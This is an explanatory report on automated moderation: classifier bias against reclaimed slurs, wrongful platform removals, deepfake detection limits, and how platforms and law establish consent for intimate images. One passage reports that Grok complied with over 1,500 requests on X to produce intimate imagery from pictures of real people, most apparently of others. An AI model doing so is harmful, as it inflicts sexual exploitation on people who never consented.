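Some people use a slur for their own group to show pride or friendship. An outsider who writes the same sentence may be insulting them, but the classifier cannot see who wrote it.

For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took 109 posts by non-binary Twitter users, blanked out the slur in each and filled the blanks with a range of slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% if the author was an outsider.

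With a gap this large, no classifier could satisfy both sets of judgements from the text alone, just as no threshold could separate the two uploads of the same photograph. But Dorn and colleagues had chosen posts that seemed non-derogatory and that an existing classifier had scored as highly toxic, so the 67-point difference describes the hardest cases rather than slurs in general.

Some texts revealed the author's identity, for instance by referring to the group as "us". Annotators agreed that the author was clearly a member of the group in 464 texts. Of the texts in this set that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 flagged, only 5% were harmful according to the annotators' labels. The evidence of identity was in the text, so these false positives came from the model's failure to use it. Stating the author's identity in the prompt only partly helped.

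Knowing the author's identity would not settle every case. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge tweets containing a slur for their own community, with 100 tweets for each of three slurs. Agreement was low on every question, never above 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, even when the annotators all made the same assumption about the author. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so it cannot represent whole communities, but the results show that members of a group may disagree about the same sentence from the same kind of author.

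The study also compared the annotators' answers with scores from Perspective, which receives no information about a tweet's author. For tweets containing the n-word, Perspective's score differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the tweet if an outsider had written it, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if the author was Black. For the other two slurs, the average difference was similar in both cases.

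Two classifiers can treat a community's language differently even when it contains no slurs. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested two on examples of queer slang that its annotators considered harmless. One flagged 7.8% of the examples and the other flagged 31.2%. Missing context can't explain the difference, since both classifiers had the same text. The stricter one may catch more real abuse, which a test on harmless examples could not measure.

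### When platforms remove the wrong things

Companies sell classifiers of this kind as ready-made services. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Google's Perspective. They found that the services flagged too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs, and often treated a group's name alone, such as "black", as a sign of hate. The services also missed hatred expressed in coded language. An audit like this can measure errors because the auditor knows the right answers in advance. Nobody has those answers for the posts on a working platform, and much of what the public knows about errors there comes from individual cases.

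Footage of war crimes is one of the best-documented examples. For *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch rechecked the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 619 of 5,396 (11%) were gone. Software that removes extremist material quickly may delete the only public copy of a video that a witness posted as evidence.

The 11% is the share of posts that disappeared, not the classifiers' error rate. We can't tell from a missing post whether software, a moderator or the uploader removed it. Some removals may also have been correct, because a video that an armed group made to recruit followers can break a platform's rules and still be evidence against that group. Human Rights Watch therefore asked for an archive where investigators could find removed material, which would help even when the classifier was right.

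In 2023, the BBC tested this by using new accounts to upload a Ukrainian journalist's footage of dead civilians. Instagram and YouTube removed most of it, and an appeal arguing that it showed war crimes failed. The appeal supplied information about purpose that the classifier lacked, but anyone could have written it, just as anyone can write a caption claiming consent.

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Kashmir Hill, *The New York Times*, 2022) describes a case in which the medical purpose of the images was missing. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to his Google account, where software that had no record of the nurse's request flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google closed the account and reported him. The police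 investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

The content of child abuse imagery is usually almost enough to establish harm, but this picture could have been sexual or medical, and the files that Google scanned did not include the nurse's request. A human reviewer had also looked at the pictures. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness, which suggests that they were looking for the medical purpose in the image itself.

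In 2025 the BBC reported that Meta had banned Instagram users for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, which the users denied. Meta restored several of the accounts after journalists asked about them, which suggests that those bans were mistakes. Outsiders can't tell what caused the mistakes without seeing the posts that triggered the bans. The software might have misclassified an innocent family photograph because it lacked context, or it might have made an error that any person looking at the same post would have noticed.

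Copyright-matching software can identify content correctly and still support a wrong claim. YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with recordings that rights holders have supplied. It may correctly recognise a song in a video whose maker has paid for a licence, but the audio doesn't show whether a licence exists. American law also permits "fair use" without a licence. Whether a use is fair depends on several things, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, and a match between two recordings doesn't establish either of these.

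### What appeals count

YouTube's first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) counted more than 700 million Content ID claims in the first half of that year. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them, and about 60% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour.

Uploaders overturned fewer than 0.6% of all claims, but they won most of the disputes they raised. The true error rate could be well above 0.6%, since many people do not know they have a defence or will not argue over a small loss of advertising revenue. It is probably well below 60%, since people with a good case are more likely to dispute a claim. A successful dispute does not always prove that the claim was a mistake, because claims also lapse when the rights holder fails to respond in time.

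The invented site with 10,000 intimate images shows how much the published figures can differ from the actual rate of wrong removals. The site removes 100 captioned images, 40 of them wrongly. If ten of the 40 people affected appeal and eight succeed, the site could truthfully report that it reversed 8% of its removals, or that 80% of appeals succeeded, although 40% of its removals were wrong. Neither figure includes the 140 non-consensual images that the site missed. Their victims may not know that the images exist, and appeals are for people whose content the site removed.

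A platform's reversals on appeal are especially likely to understate errors that come from missing context. A second reviewer can easily correct a machine that mistook a sand dune for a naked body. But if the deciding fact is a contract or a nurse's request, the appeal succeeds only if the user can supply that fact and the company believes it.

### Who decides what the right answer was?

Some companies also estimate errors across all their decisions, which avoids relying on complaints. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* (2025), Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, meaning that the content may not have broken its policies.

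That definition measures whether a decision fits the rules, and the result depends on what the people checking the decision can see. If a site that allows nudity leaves up the photograph that the former partner posted, an auditor who sees only the photograph would record a correct decision, because nothing in it suggests a violation. The classifier and the auditor lack the same fact, so each harm they both miss is counted as a correct decision and raises the site's measured accuracy.

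The choice of auditor matters even when everyone sees the same text. In *ModelCitizens*, people inside and outside the group that a post was about disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, so a company could change its measured accuracy considerably by choosing one panel over the other, without altering the classifier. Suvarna and colleagues argue for using the judgement of the people targeted, but Chance and colleagues found low agreement within such groups, so many posts would still have no single right answer.

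Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *ToxiREX*, using Reddit threads in six languages. Native speakers labelled nearly 3,000 comments with the preceding conversation in view. The researchers found that many of the labellers' disagreements reflected defensible readings of the same comment. Averaging these readings produces a usable label, but a classifier whose output differs from the average is not necessarily wrong.

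Definitions cause another kind of apparent error. All four models that Wang and Song tested failed on the same 26 examples, and 24 of these were attacks on individuals or on groups without legal protection, such as "You are human garbage." The models flagged these attacks as hate speech, but under the benchmark's definition they are only abusive, because they do not target a protected group. Someone who wants all abuse removed would count those 24 flags as correct.

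### Separating missing context from ordinary mistakes

A classifier's mistake comes from missing context only if it received too little information to decide correctly. One way to test this is to compare the classifier with people who had the same information. Yue did so with 1.25 million news comments whose raters saw only the comment itself. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

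Neither the model nor the raters had seen the thread, so its absence can't explain why the model did so much worse. Changing one word can change the model's classification. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Showing the model the parent comment increased this distortion. Researchers who counted these false positives against labels given in context might easily have blamed them on the missing conversation.

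Wang and Song used a similar method to study missed abuse, changing only the group that each sentence attacked. One model, Hy4 Preview, flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful but allowed the same sentence about women, treating it as personal dislike. Across 325 hateful sentence patterns, it missed attacks on women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical attacks on other groups, even though each sentence contained everything needed for a consistent decision.

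Better training can remove mistakes like these, but it cannot reduce the Bayes error. Of the studies here, the re-reading of the Twitter labels comes closest to measuring the split between the two, and it found that context was necessary for 55% of the changes. But that figure is a share of changed human labels on one platform, and the context was limited to earlier tweets. No comparable figure exists for errors about consent, licences or medical purpose, because raters in these experiments never learned such facts.

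To estimate how much classifier error comes from missing context, an auditor would have to draw a random sample of removals, including uncontested ones, and ask the people involved for evidence of the missing facts. The auditor would also need a sample of content that the platform left up, and would have to find the people shown in it. Reviewers could then judge each item twice, first with only what the classifier received and then with the evidence. The classifier errors due to missing context would be those that reviewers also made on the first pass but corrected on the second.

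## Can deepfake detection show that an image is harmful?

Deepfake detection deals with provenance. It can help establish whether AI made or altered a file. There are three kinds of tool for this, and they rely on different evidence.

### What the three kinds of tool measure

A deepfake detector is an output classifier trained on real and generated examples to look for statistical traces that generation leaves behind. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed et al., 2026) sorts detectors into three families. Artifact methods look for low-level traces, such as odd patterns in an image's frequencies. Feature classifiers use a large pretrained vision model to turn the image into a list of numbers, then classify those numbers. Reconstruction methods measure how closely a generator can reproduce the image, since generators usually reproduce generated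 images more faithfully than photographs.

A watermark is an invisible signal that the generator embeds in an image while making it. Detecting the signal requires a matching decoder, as with Google's SynthID. Watermarks are meant to survive cropping and filters, but they can identify only images from generators that use them. Anyone can run a model with downloadable weights that adds no watermark, or retrain one to stop adding it.

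Content credentials are signed metadata under the C2PA standard. When a camera or editing program saves a file, it records facts such as the time and the changes made, and signs the record together with a hash of the pixels. If someone alters the pixels without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. However, ordinary processing often strips the metadata.

A watermark or a valid credential can be strong evidence, but its absence proves little. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that both schemes depend on voluntary adoption. When a file has neither, only a detector can help.

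None of these tools measures consent. A credential might accurately record that a phone took the woman's photograph on a certain evening and that nobody has edited it since. The record would be the same whether she posted the file or her former partner did.

### How accurate are detectors outside the laboratory?

Researchers often report a detector's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

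Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected media that people had flagged as possible deepfakes in 2024. Three open-source image detectors averaged an AUC of 0.97 on the test sets from their original papers, but only 0.54 on this collection. The average for three video detectors fell from 0.93 to 0.55, and for three audio detectors from almost 1 to 0.51. The best commercial tools did better, correctly classifying 82% of images, 78% of videos and 89% of audio recordings. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The collection is also harder to classify than typical posts, since people tend to flag what they can't judge themselves.

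Some of the gap comes from poor tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) adjusted the training settings of one of the open-source image detectors and reached 81%, nearly matching the best commercial tool.

Ordinary editing causes further errors. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, tested detectors on clips from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, then studied the effects of common edits separately. Adding a visible, semi-transparent logo cut one detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 65.8%. Heavy skin smoothing, a popular beauty filter, raised the share of genuine samples that another detector labelled fake from 27% to 39%.

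Detectors also do poorly on new generators. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make short clips of people speaking. They tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The best had an AUC of 0.70, and several were close to guessing. Volunteers recognised only 52.6% of the fakes but 76% of the real videos.

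Much of that failure came from old training data. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from one of the new generators, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. Retraining it on clips from a different generator lowered its average score, so newer data can help but does not do so reliably.

The table compares results on older or laboratory material with results on newer or real-world material. The studies use different measures, so the rows show the size of each drop but do not rank the studies.

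| Study | What was measured | Older or laboratory material | Newer or real-world material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Average AUC of three image detectors | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Shykula and colleagues | AUC of the detector that did best on the new videos | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Yang and colleagues | Accuracy of LAA-Net, a face-forgery detector | 99% | 69% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Best accuracy among twenty image detectors | 99.5% (2022 generators) | 76% (2026 generators) |

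Accuracy can mislead here, as it did on the invented site, where removing nothing scored 98%. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political images and videos that had circulated on social media, most of them fake. Calling everything fake would have scored 86% on the images and 82% on the videos. The best commercial tool reached 93.5% on images, but none of the three commercial video tools beat 82%. No detector from a university or government programme had an AUC above 0.75.

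None of these tests used media altered to fool the detectors being tested. When Hashmi and colleagues made such changes, too small for people to notice, all twenty of their detectors fell below 2% accuracy.

Better detectors may make up some of this loss, but Hashmi and colleagues argue that the improvement has a limit. A generator can sometimes reproduce a photograph exactly, for instance because it memorised the picture during training. The same pixels could then come from a camera or a model, and no detector could tell which from the pixels alone. Detecting provenance therefore has a Bayes error of its own, though nobody knows how large it is.

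### What would a perfect detector leave open?

Suppose a detector made no mistakes at all. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, use a two-by-two table to show why it still could not identify NCII:

| | With consent | Without consent |
|---|---|---|
| **Synthetic** | Artistic nudity that someone makes with AI to express themselves | Synthetic NCII |
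| **Authentic** | Consensual pornography | NCII taken with a camera |

A detector can identify the correct row for an image, but the column depends on consent, which it cannot detect. Both uploads of the woman's photograph belong in the bottom row, and a perfect detector would correctly label both authentic.

Knowing that an image is synthetic can still change the odds that it is non-consensual. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 images on the invented site are synthetic, and that these include 120 of the 200 non-consensual ones. If the site used a perfect detector to remove every synthetic image, it would remove 60% of the non-consensual images. It would also remove 880 consensual images and leave 80 non-consensual photographs online, for a total of 960 mistakes about consent.

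### Harm to the viewer and harm to the person shown

Qiwei and colleagues explain the mismatch by separating two kinds of harm. Viewer-centric harm comes from deception, as when someone loses money after trusting a fake video of Elon Musk offering an investment. It also includes the wider loss of trust in real recordings. Subject-centric harm falls on the person shown when someone uses her likeness in a way she did not agree to, whether or not anyone believes the picture. One deepfake can cause both. For example, a fake speech can mislead voters and harm the politician it depicts.

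A "made with AI" label addresses deception by giving viewers of a fake speech a reason not to believe it. The same label on synthetic NCII leaves the picture online for people to view and share. Forums that host such material already label it as fake, which suggests that their users don't need to be deceived. The Oversight Board rejected labelling as a remedy in a 2024 case for much the same reason.

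If a platform labels synthetic pictures instead of removing them, an abuser who declares that a picture is AI-generated may avoid any penalty. A ban on nudity would prevent some of this, but not all synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) shows nudity. Qiwei and colleagues, for example, include edits that remove a woman's hijab.

Other researchers also put consent ahead of deception. Mahr (2026) argues in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio‑technical continuation of gendered power* that the central harm is making and circulating the images without consent. In an interview with Lawfare, the researcher Elissa Redmiles named the use of someone's likeness without consent as one of the main harms.

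Still, a label may help the person shown. If her employer has seen a synthetic picture and thinks it is real, proof that it is fake could protect her job. Qiwei and colleagues call for ways to verify content that protect victims' privacy and help people defend themselves against deepfakes. Someone could give her that proof privately, without publicly labelling a picture that stays online.

### When an "authentic" verdict hurts the victim

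A woman whose former partner has posted a real photograph of her can say that it is a deepfake, and people who know how easy deepfakes are to make may believe her. If the platform then labels the photograph authentic, she loses that protection. Qiwei and colleagues argue that the label would in effect confirm her exposure to everyone who sees it.

They also suggest that abusers could use detectors to sort real pictures from synthetic ones and then harass the people in the real ones. In one experiment they cite, people were less aroused by sexual images identified as AI-generated, so some users may have a reason to look for authentic ones.

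This argument is about likely consequences, and Qiwei and colleagues do not measure how often victims rely on doubt about whether an image is real or how often abusers use detectors. Some victims may instead want proof that a photograph is real, because it could help with a complaint to the police. A private forensic report would give them that proof without a public label.

It may become easier to deny that a photograph is real. Hashmi and colleagues built a tool that certifies an image as authentic only if none of the generators it tests can closely reproduce it. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of 3,000 Reddit images (37%), while generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79 (less than 3%). As generators improve, the tool can certify fewer real photographs. That may help a woman deny that a picture is real, but it also helps a politician dismiss a genuine recording.

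### Which harms have researchers worked on?

Qiwei and colleagues reviewed the literature to find out how often technical work on deepfakes considers synthetic NCII. They searched Google Scholar for papers from 2020 to 2025 that paired a term such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark" with one such as "deepfake", "synthetic image" or "diffusion". The search returned 965 papers. They kept preprints, papers from six leading conferences, and papers from other venues with more than 80 citations, which left 379. They then took the 100 most cited and discarded one retracted paper and unrelated work, such as papers on finding tumours with diffusion models.

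Of the 39 remaining papers, 34 did not mention synthetic NCII. The other five mentioned it in passing, for example in an introduction, but proposed general methods rather than defences designed specifically for it.

The selection limits what these numbers can show. The search terms describe tools for establishing authenticity, so the review was likely to find such tools and miss other defences. For example, Qiwei and colleagues cite methods that make tiny changes to a photograph so that a generator cannot easily edit it or learn the person's face. Ranking by citations also favours older papers, and work on synthetic NCII may be too recent to rank highly. The final list includes an unrelated paper on recognising three-dimensional point clouds, but excluding it would make the count 33 of 38, which hardly changes the result.

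The review therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that the most cited work on authenticity tools rarely considers synthetic NCII. Qiwei and colleagues also write that such imagery probably accounts for more than half of all generative AI use, but the reports they cite cover only the chatbot Grok and deepfake videos, not generative AI use as a whole.

A larger review, *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026), reached a similar result using a different method. It classified 438 papers on deepfakes published between 2017 and 2025. The search included terms for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), yet only one paper was mainly about NCII made by the victim's peers. Of the 389 papers that addressed a specific threat, 71% were about face swaps and talking-head videos of the kind associated with public figures. None of 13 widely cited benchmarks covered peer-made NCII.

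Raza sorted the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, without checking the results against a hand-labelled sample. Both reviews also favour machine-learning and computer-vision venues. Raza acknowledges that this focus misses work in computer security and human-computer interaction, where some of the research on NCII appears.

The gap exists partly because researchers can publish celebrity face swaps for others to train on, but sharing NCII would repeat the abuse. Raza suggests sending the detector to an organisation that already holds such images, so that the images never leave it. Raza also proposes using the software differently, to find other images of a victim from a few photographs she supplies. That would help establish who is in a picture, which a deepfake detector doesn't attempt.

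### Where detection does help

Fraud is the clearest case for better detectors, because the victim is usually the person who is deceived. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. A reliable warning during the call would have given the employee a strong reason to stop, since a real finance chief has little reason to appear as a deepfake. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) describes more recent cases, including fake videos of the Governor of the Bank of Italy promoting investment scams.

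Content credentials would help someone who receives a fraudulent phone call less. Raza notes that they can show that an authenticated source produced a recording, but a live call carries no signature to prove that the caller is the recipient's daughter. Detecting a fake voice during a call has to work within seconds and on poor-quality sound, and Raza found no papers on it.

Detection can expose a fabricated news video, but not a real one presented with a false description. A perfect detector would classify the video of the shelled apartment block as authentic whichever war it came from. Lin and colleagues warn that labelling only AI-generated content may lead people to trust misleading posts that carry no label. There is also little sign that detectors have exposed many fabricated videos so far. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024,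 and it was mostly journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users who exposed the fakes that did circulate.

Detection can also provide evidence about consent, once someone has established that the person shown is real. A woman in an intimate photograph may have posed for it and agreed to its publication. But if the image is a holiday photograph altered by software to make her appear naked, she never posed for it that way, and someone else probably made it.

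The combination matters a great deal on the invented site. Suppose that 850 of the site's 1,000 synthetic images show invented people and the other 150 show real ones. All 120 non-consensual synthetic images must then be among those 150.

| What the site knows about an image | Images | Non-consensual | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is synthetic | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| It shows a real person | 9,150 | 200 | 2.2% |
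| It is synthetic and shows a real person | 150 | 120 | 80% |

Non-consent is unlikely given either fact alone but probable given both. Under the cost rule, removing the 150 images would be worthwhile even if a wrong removal were almost four times as bad as a miss.

Real data are consistent with this, though they can't confirm the 80%. Fontana and colleagues examined 1,526 exchanges on X in which someone asked Grok for intimate imagery based on a picture of a person and Grok complied. In 1,469 of them (96%), the user referred to the person as someone else, and in the other 57 the user claimed to be the person shown. One annotator made these judgements from the wording alone. A user might have had a friend's permission, or might have lied about being the person in the picture, so the 96% doesn't measure how many people had refused consent.

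Qiwei and colleagues recommend using detection as a hidden flag instead of a public label. If a flagged picture is sexualised and appears to show a real person, the platform would restrict it or send it for review. They argue that a platform can often undo a temporary restriction on a consensual picture, while the harm from leaving abuse online is irreversible. The Oversight Board has likewise treated AI generation as a signal of non-consent.

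The platform would still have to find out whether the person is real, perhaps from her own report or from a face-similarity check. Even a perfect detector would not flag the site's 80 non-consensual photographs, because they are authentic.

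## How do platforms establish consent that an image does not show?

When an image does not show whether someone consented, a platform has to decide whose word to accept: that of the person shown, someone who knows her, or the uploader. A dispute about a short Instagram video shows why that choice matters.

### An eight-second video

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman moving and adjusting a close-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, software at Meta, Instagram's owner, flagged the post as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but no person reviewed it. Two users then reported it for pornography, and one of them appealed when it stayed up, but still no person reviewed the post.

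That user turned to the Oversight Board. According to the Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the user said the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The friend had already closed her account. After the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists watched the video and concluded that it broke no rule. They left it up but hid it from users under 18.

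Meta removes an image as NCII only if it meets three conditions. The image must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person must be nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose, and AI-generated images count. Finally, there must be a sign that the person did not consent to sharing. Meta accepts these signs:

- a vengeful context, such as a hostile caption, comment or page title
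- an independent source, such as police records, media reports or a victim's representative
- a report from the person shown, or from someone with the same name

Meta and the Board disagreed only about the last condition.

| Condition | Meta | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial, private setting | Met, by implication | Met |
| Nude, nearly nude or sexual | Met, because of her clothing | Met |
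| Sign of non-consent | Not met | Met, because AI impersonation is non-consensual by default |

Meta told the Board that the video would have broken the NCII rule if the woman herself had reported it. Her report would not have changed the video, so an output classifier would have given it the same score either way.

Meta said that nothing had indicated that the woman was "a real person". The Board was concerned that Meta had inferred this because nobody had reported the video. The lack of a report is good evidence that nobody was harmed only if most victims would find the video and report it. Many never learn that such a video exists, and this woman no longer had an account she could use to look for it.

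The form people use to report a video also affects what Meta learns. The Integrity Institute describes the users' reports as complaints about impersonation, but the Board's decision records them as complaints about pornography. A moderator can assess a pornography complaint by watching the video, but won't learn from the complaint that the woman is real or that she objects. The Board therefore recommended a separate category for AI-generated sexualized impersonation, available worldwide. Meta already had a special form that distinguished intimate images from deepfakes, but at the time of the decision only residents of Texas and Florida could use it.

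The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It rejected the age limit, as it had rejected "made with AI" labels, because adults could still watch and share the video.

### Should a friend's report be enough?

Meta accepts some reports from third parties, including the police, the media and organisations it has approved as trusted partners. It doesn't rely on ordinary users who say they are acting for the person shown, because it cannot reliably check whether that person authorised them. It fears that people would make false claims about images that consenting adults shared. For instance, an estranged relative could report an adult performer's own pictures.

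The Board holds that AI-generated sexualized impersonation is non-consensual by default. That is plausible if "impersonation" means using a real woman's likeness without her permission, but then Meta first has to establish that the woman in the video is real and did not make or approve it. The Board would look for clues in captions, comments and page titles. If there were none, and the uploader had disclosed the use of AI, the Board would let Meta conclude that the video showed an invented person.

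The Board also proposed "connected accounts", which would let a user name friends or relatives in advance who could report intimate images on her behalf. Meta would then know that she had authorised them. This would probably not have helped the woman in the video, because she had closed her account. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider reports from anyone who recognised a person who had no account. That rule would have covered a report from her friend, but Meta would again have had no way to check that the woman had authorised her friend to make it.

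A friend's report deserves less weight when more reports are false. Of the 10,000 intimate images on the invented site, 200 are non-consensual. Suppose third parties correctly report 50 of these. The table shows how the value of a report changes as people also report more consensual images, by mistake or out of malice.

| Consensual images reported | Share of reported images that are non-consensual | Removal is worthwhile if a miss is at least |
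|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 0.1 times as bad as a wrong removal |
| 50 | 50% | equally bad |
| 500 | 9% | 10 times as bad |

Neither Meta nor the Board gives the actual number of false reports. That number could rise once people learn that a stranger's report is enough to remove a picture. But even in the last row, a reported image is more than four times as likely to be non-consensual as a typical image on the site. A platform could reasonably respond with something milder than removal. The Integrity Institute suggests that platforms stop recommending a reported post and prevent resharing until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer would still need evidence, such as the ordinary photograph used to make the video.

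In its reply, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), Meta promised to carry out the Board's order within seven days. A September update marked all three recommendations as "assessing feasibility", but the explanation for the recommendation to add a new sign of non-consent reads more like a refusal, since Meta does not believe it is "operationally feasible". Meta argued that people sometimes share AI-generated near-nudity consensually, including images of themselves, and that removing these images as NCII would be disproportionate.

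This objection fits a rule against all AI-generated intimate images better than the rule the Board proposed, because a woman who posts a synthetic picture of herself is not impersonating anyone. But a moderator may not know that the account belongs to her, so Meta could still make the mistake it describes under the narrower rule.

Meta was still considering connected accounts and a separate reporting category. Its main concern about connected accounts was how to verify at scale that a reporter has authority from the person shown. Designating an account in advance solves only part of this problem, because it proves that one account holder trusts another, not that the first is the person shown. Someone could open an account in a performer's name, designate a second account and use it to report her pictures.

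Face recognition could connect an account to a face. The Integrity Institute suggests letting people opt to register their facial features so that a platform could look for unauthorised uses of their likeness. It also warns that such systems make more errors for some marginalised groups, and it would limit the systems to preventing abuse. The Board considered the idea and rejected it because of concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias.

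### When newspapers supplied the evidence

The Oversight Board had already faced the question of evidence in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a decision about AI-generated nudes of two women, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. Another user had posted an identical copy of the American image earlier. Meta's specialists had removed that copy and added its hash to a bank, so software deleted the new upload automatically.

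A user reported the Indian image for pornography. Meta's software closed the report after 48 hours without a review, and later closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

The Board asked why Meta had added only the American image to its bank. Meta answered that media reports had shown that image was spreading, and that it had found no such reports about the Indian one. It then added the Indian image too. Meta had used news coverage to decide whether to look for copies, but it also accepts coverage of a leak as one sign of non-consent. The Board warned against relying too heavily on media coverage, because journalists rarely write about private individuals. In a public comment on the 2026 case, the human rights organisation WITNESS said that a lack of media coverage is not evidence of consent.

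Meta could remove both nudes without a sign of non-consent because they broke its rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", under which it presumes that the person shown would object. That rule did not cover the Instagram video because Meta defines near-nudity more narrowly there than in its NCII rule, so the woman in her dress counted as "near nude" only under the NCII rule.

In 2024 the Board recommended treating AI generation or manipulation as a sign of non-consent. It considered going further and presuming that all intimate images are non-consensual, but decided that this would remove too much legitimate content and was not feasible with the automated tools Meta then used. Meta added AI-generated images to its definition of NCII in 2025 but still did not treat AI generation as a sign of non-consent. The recommendation Meta resisted in 2026 was a narrower version of the 2024 one.

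### Fingerprinting an image before anyone posts it

A woman who has a copy of an intimate picture can object to its publication in advance. StopNCII, a free service that Meta developed with the British charity SWGfL, lets her send platforms a hash of the picture without sending the picture itself. *How StopNCII.org Works* and StopNCII's *FAQ* describe the process:

1. She selects the image or video on her own phone or computer.
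2. Software on the device calculates a hash. Only the hash leaves the device.
3. She receives a case number and a PIN, which she needs to check or withdraw the case.
4. StopNCII sends the hash to participating companies, which compare it with the files that people upload.
5. If a file matches, the company reviews it and removes it if it breaks the company's own policy.

For photographs, the service uses PDQ and PhotoDNA, two perceptual hashing methods that usually give similar pictures similar hashes. A platform can therefore recognise a copy that someone has resized slightly or saved at lower quality. Cropping the picture or adding a filter may change the hash too much for a match, in which case the woman has to submit the altered version separately.

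For videos, the service uses MD5, which matches only exact copies. Changing one byte produces a different hash, so shortening a video or saving it in another format prevents a match.

A new deepfake doesn't match any earlier file. If an abuser generates 20 pictures of a woman, she needs a hash for each, and she can make the hashes only after obtaining the pictures. *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, the service's home page, lists having the file as a condition of use. That excludes a woman who knows someone secretly filmed her but has never seen the recording. Companies outside the scheme don't check the hashes, and most messaging services can't, because encryption hides the files from them.

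The service also takes on trust that the person who submits a hash is the person in the picture and that she refused consent. Friends may not submit a hash for her. StopNCII never receives the picture and does not keep names. This privacy makes the service safer for victims, but it also means that StopNCII cannot check who she is and has no independent evidence that she refused consent.

When a company finds an image that matches a submitted hash, its reviewers can reject the hash if the image is a politician's official portrait, but if the image is intimate, they can't tell whether the woman shown submitted the hash. Someone could submit hashes of a performer's publicity photographs, and a site that treated every match as proof of non-consent would remove the photographs.

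The effect of a match depends on the platform because, as SWGfL explains, each partner applies its own policy. A site that bans all nudity can remove a matching nude without considering consent, but a site that allows nudity has to decide whether an anonymous objection is enough to justify removal.

The woman can withdraw the case, but participating companies reserve the right to keep enforcing their policies once they know of the hash. If she later wants to publish the picture herself, they may still block it.

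### A signed statement and 48 hours

In the United States, a statement from the person shown can now legally require a platform to remove an image. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a reporting process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing this part of the law on 19 May 2026 (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

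A valid request must be in writing and has four parts, which law firms such as Nelson Mullins (2025) have set out for their clients:

- the signature of the person shown or of someone authorised to act for her
- a description of the image and enough information to find it
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that someone published it without her consent
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. Each violation can cost it $53,088. The FTC advises platforms to accept requests from people without accounts and to use hashing to keep removed images from returning.

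If a woman's former partner posts her photograph without her consent, she can sign a statement saying so, and the platform has to act on it. Her request doesn't have to include proof, such as a police report, a hostile caption or a newspaper article.

The law also allows for authorised representatives, whom Meta finds hard to verify when they are ordinary users. The law probably would not have covered the Instagram video, because its definition of an intimate image requires uncovered private parts or sexual activity, and the video showed underwear.

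If a platform misses the deadline, people can complain to the FTC through a website given in the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The FTC also wrote to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into nudes. MLex's *US FTC warns companies about compliance with TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reported the letters a day after enforcement began.

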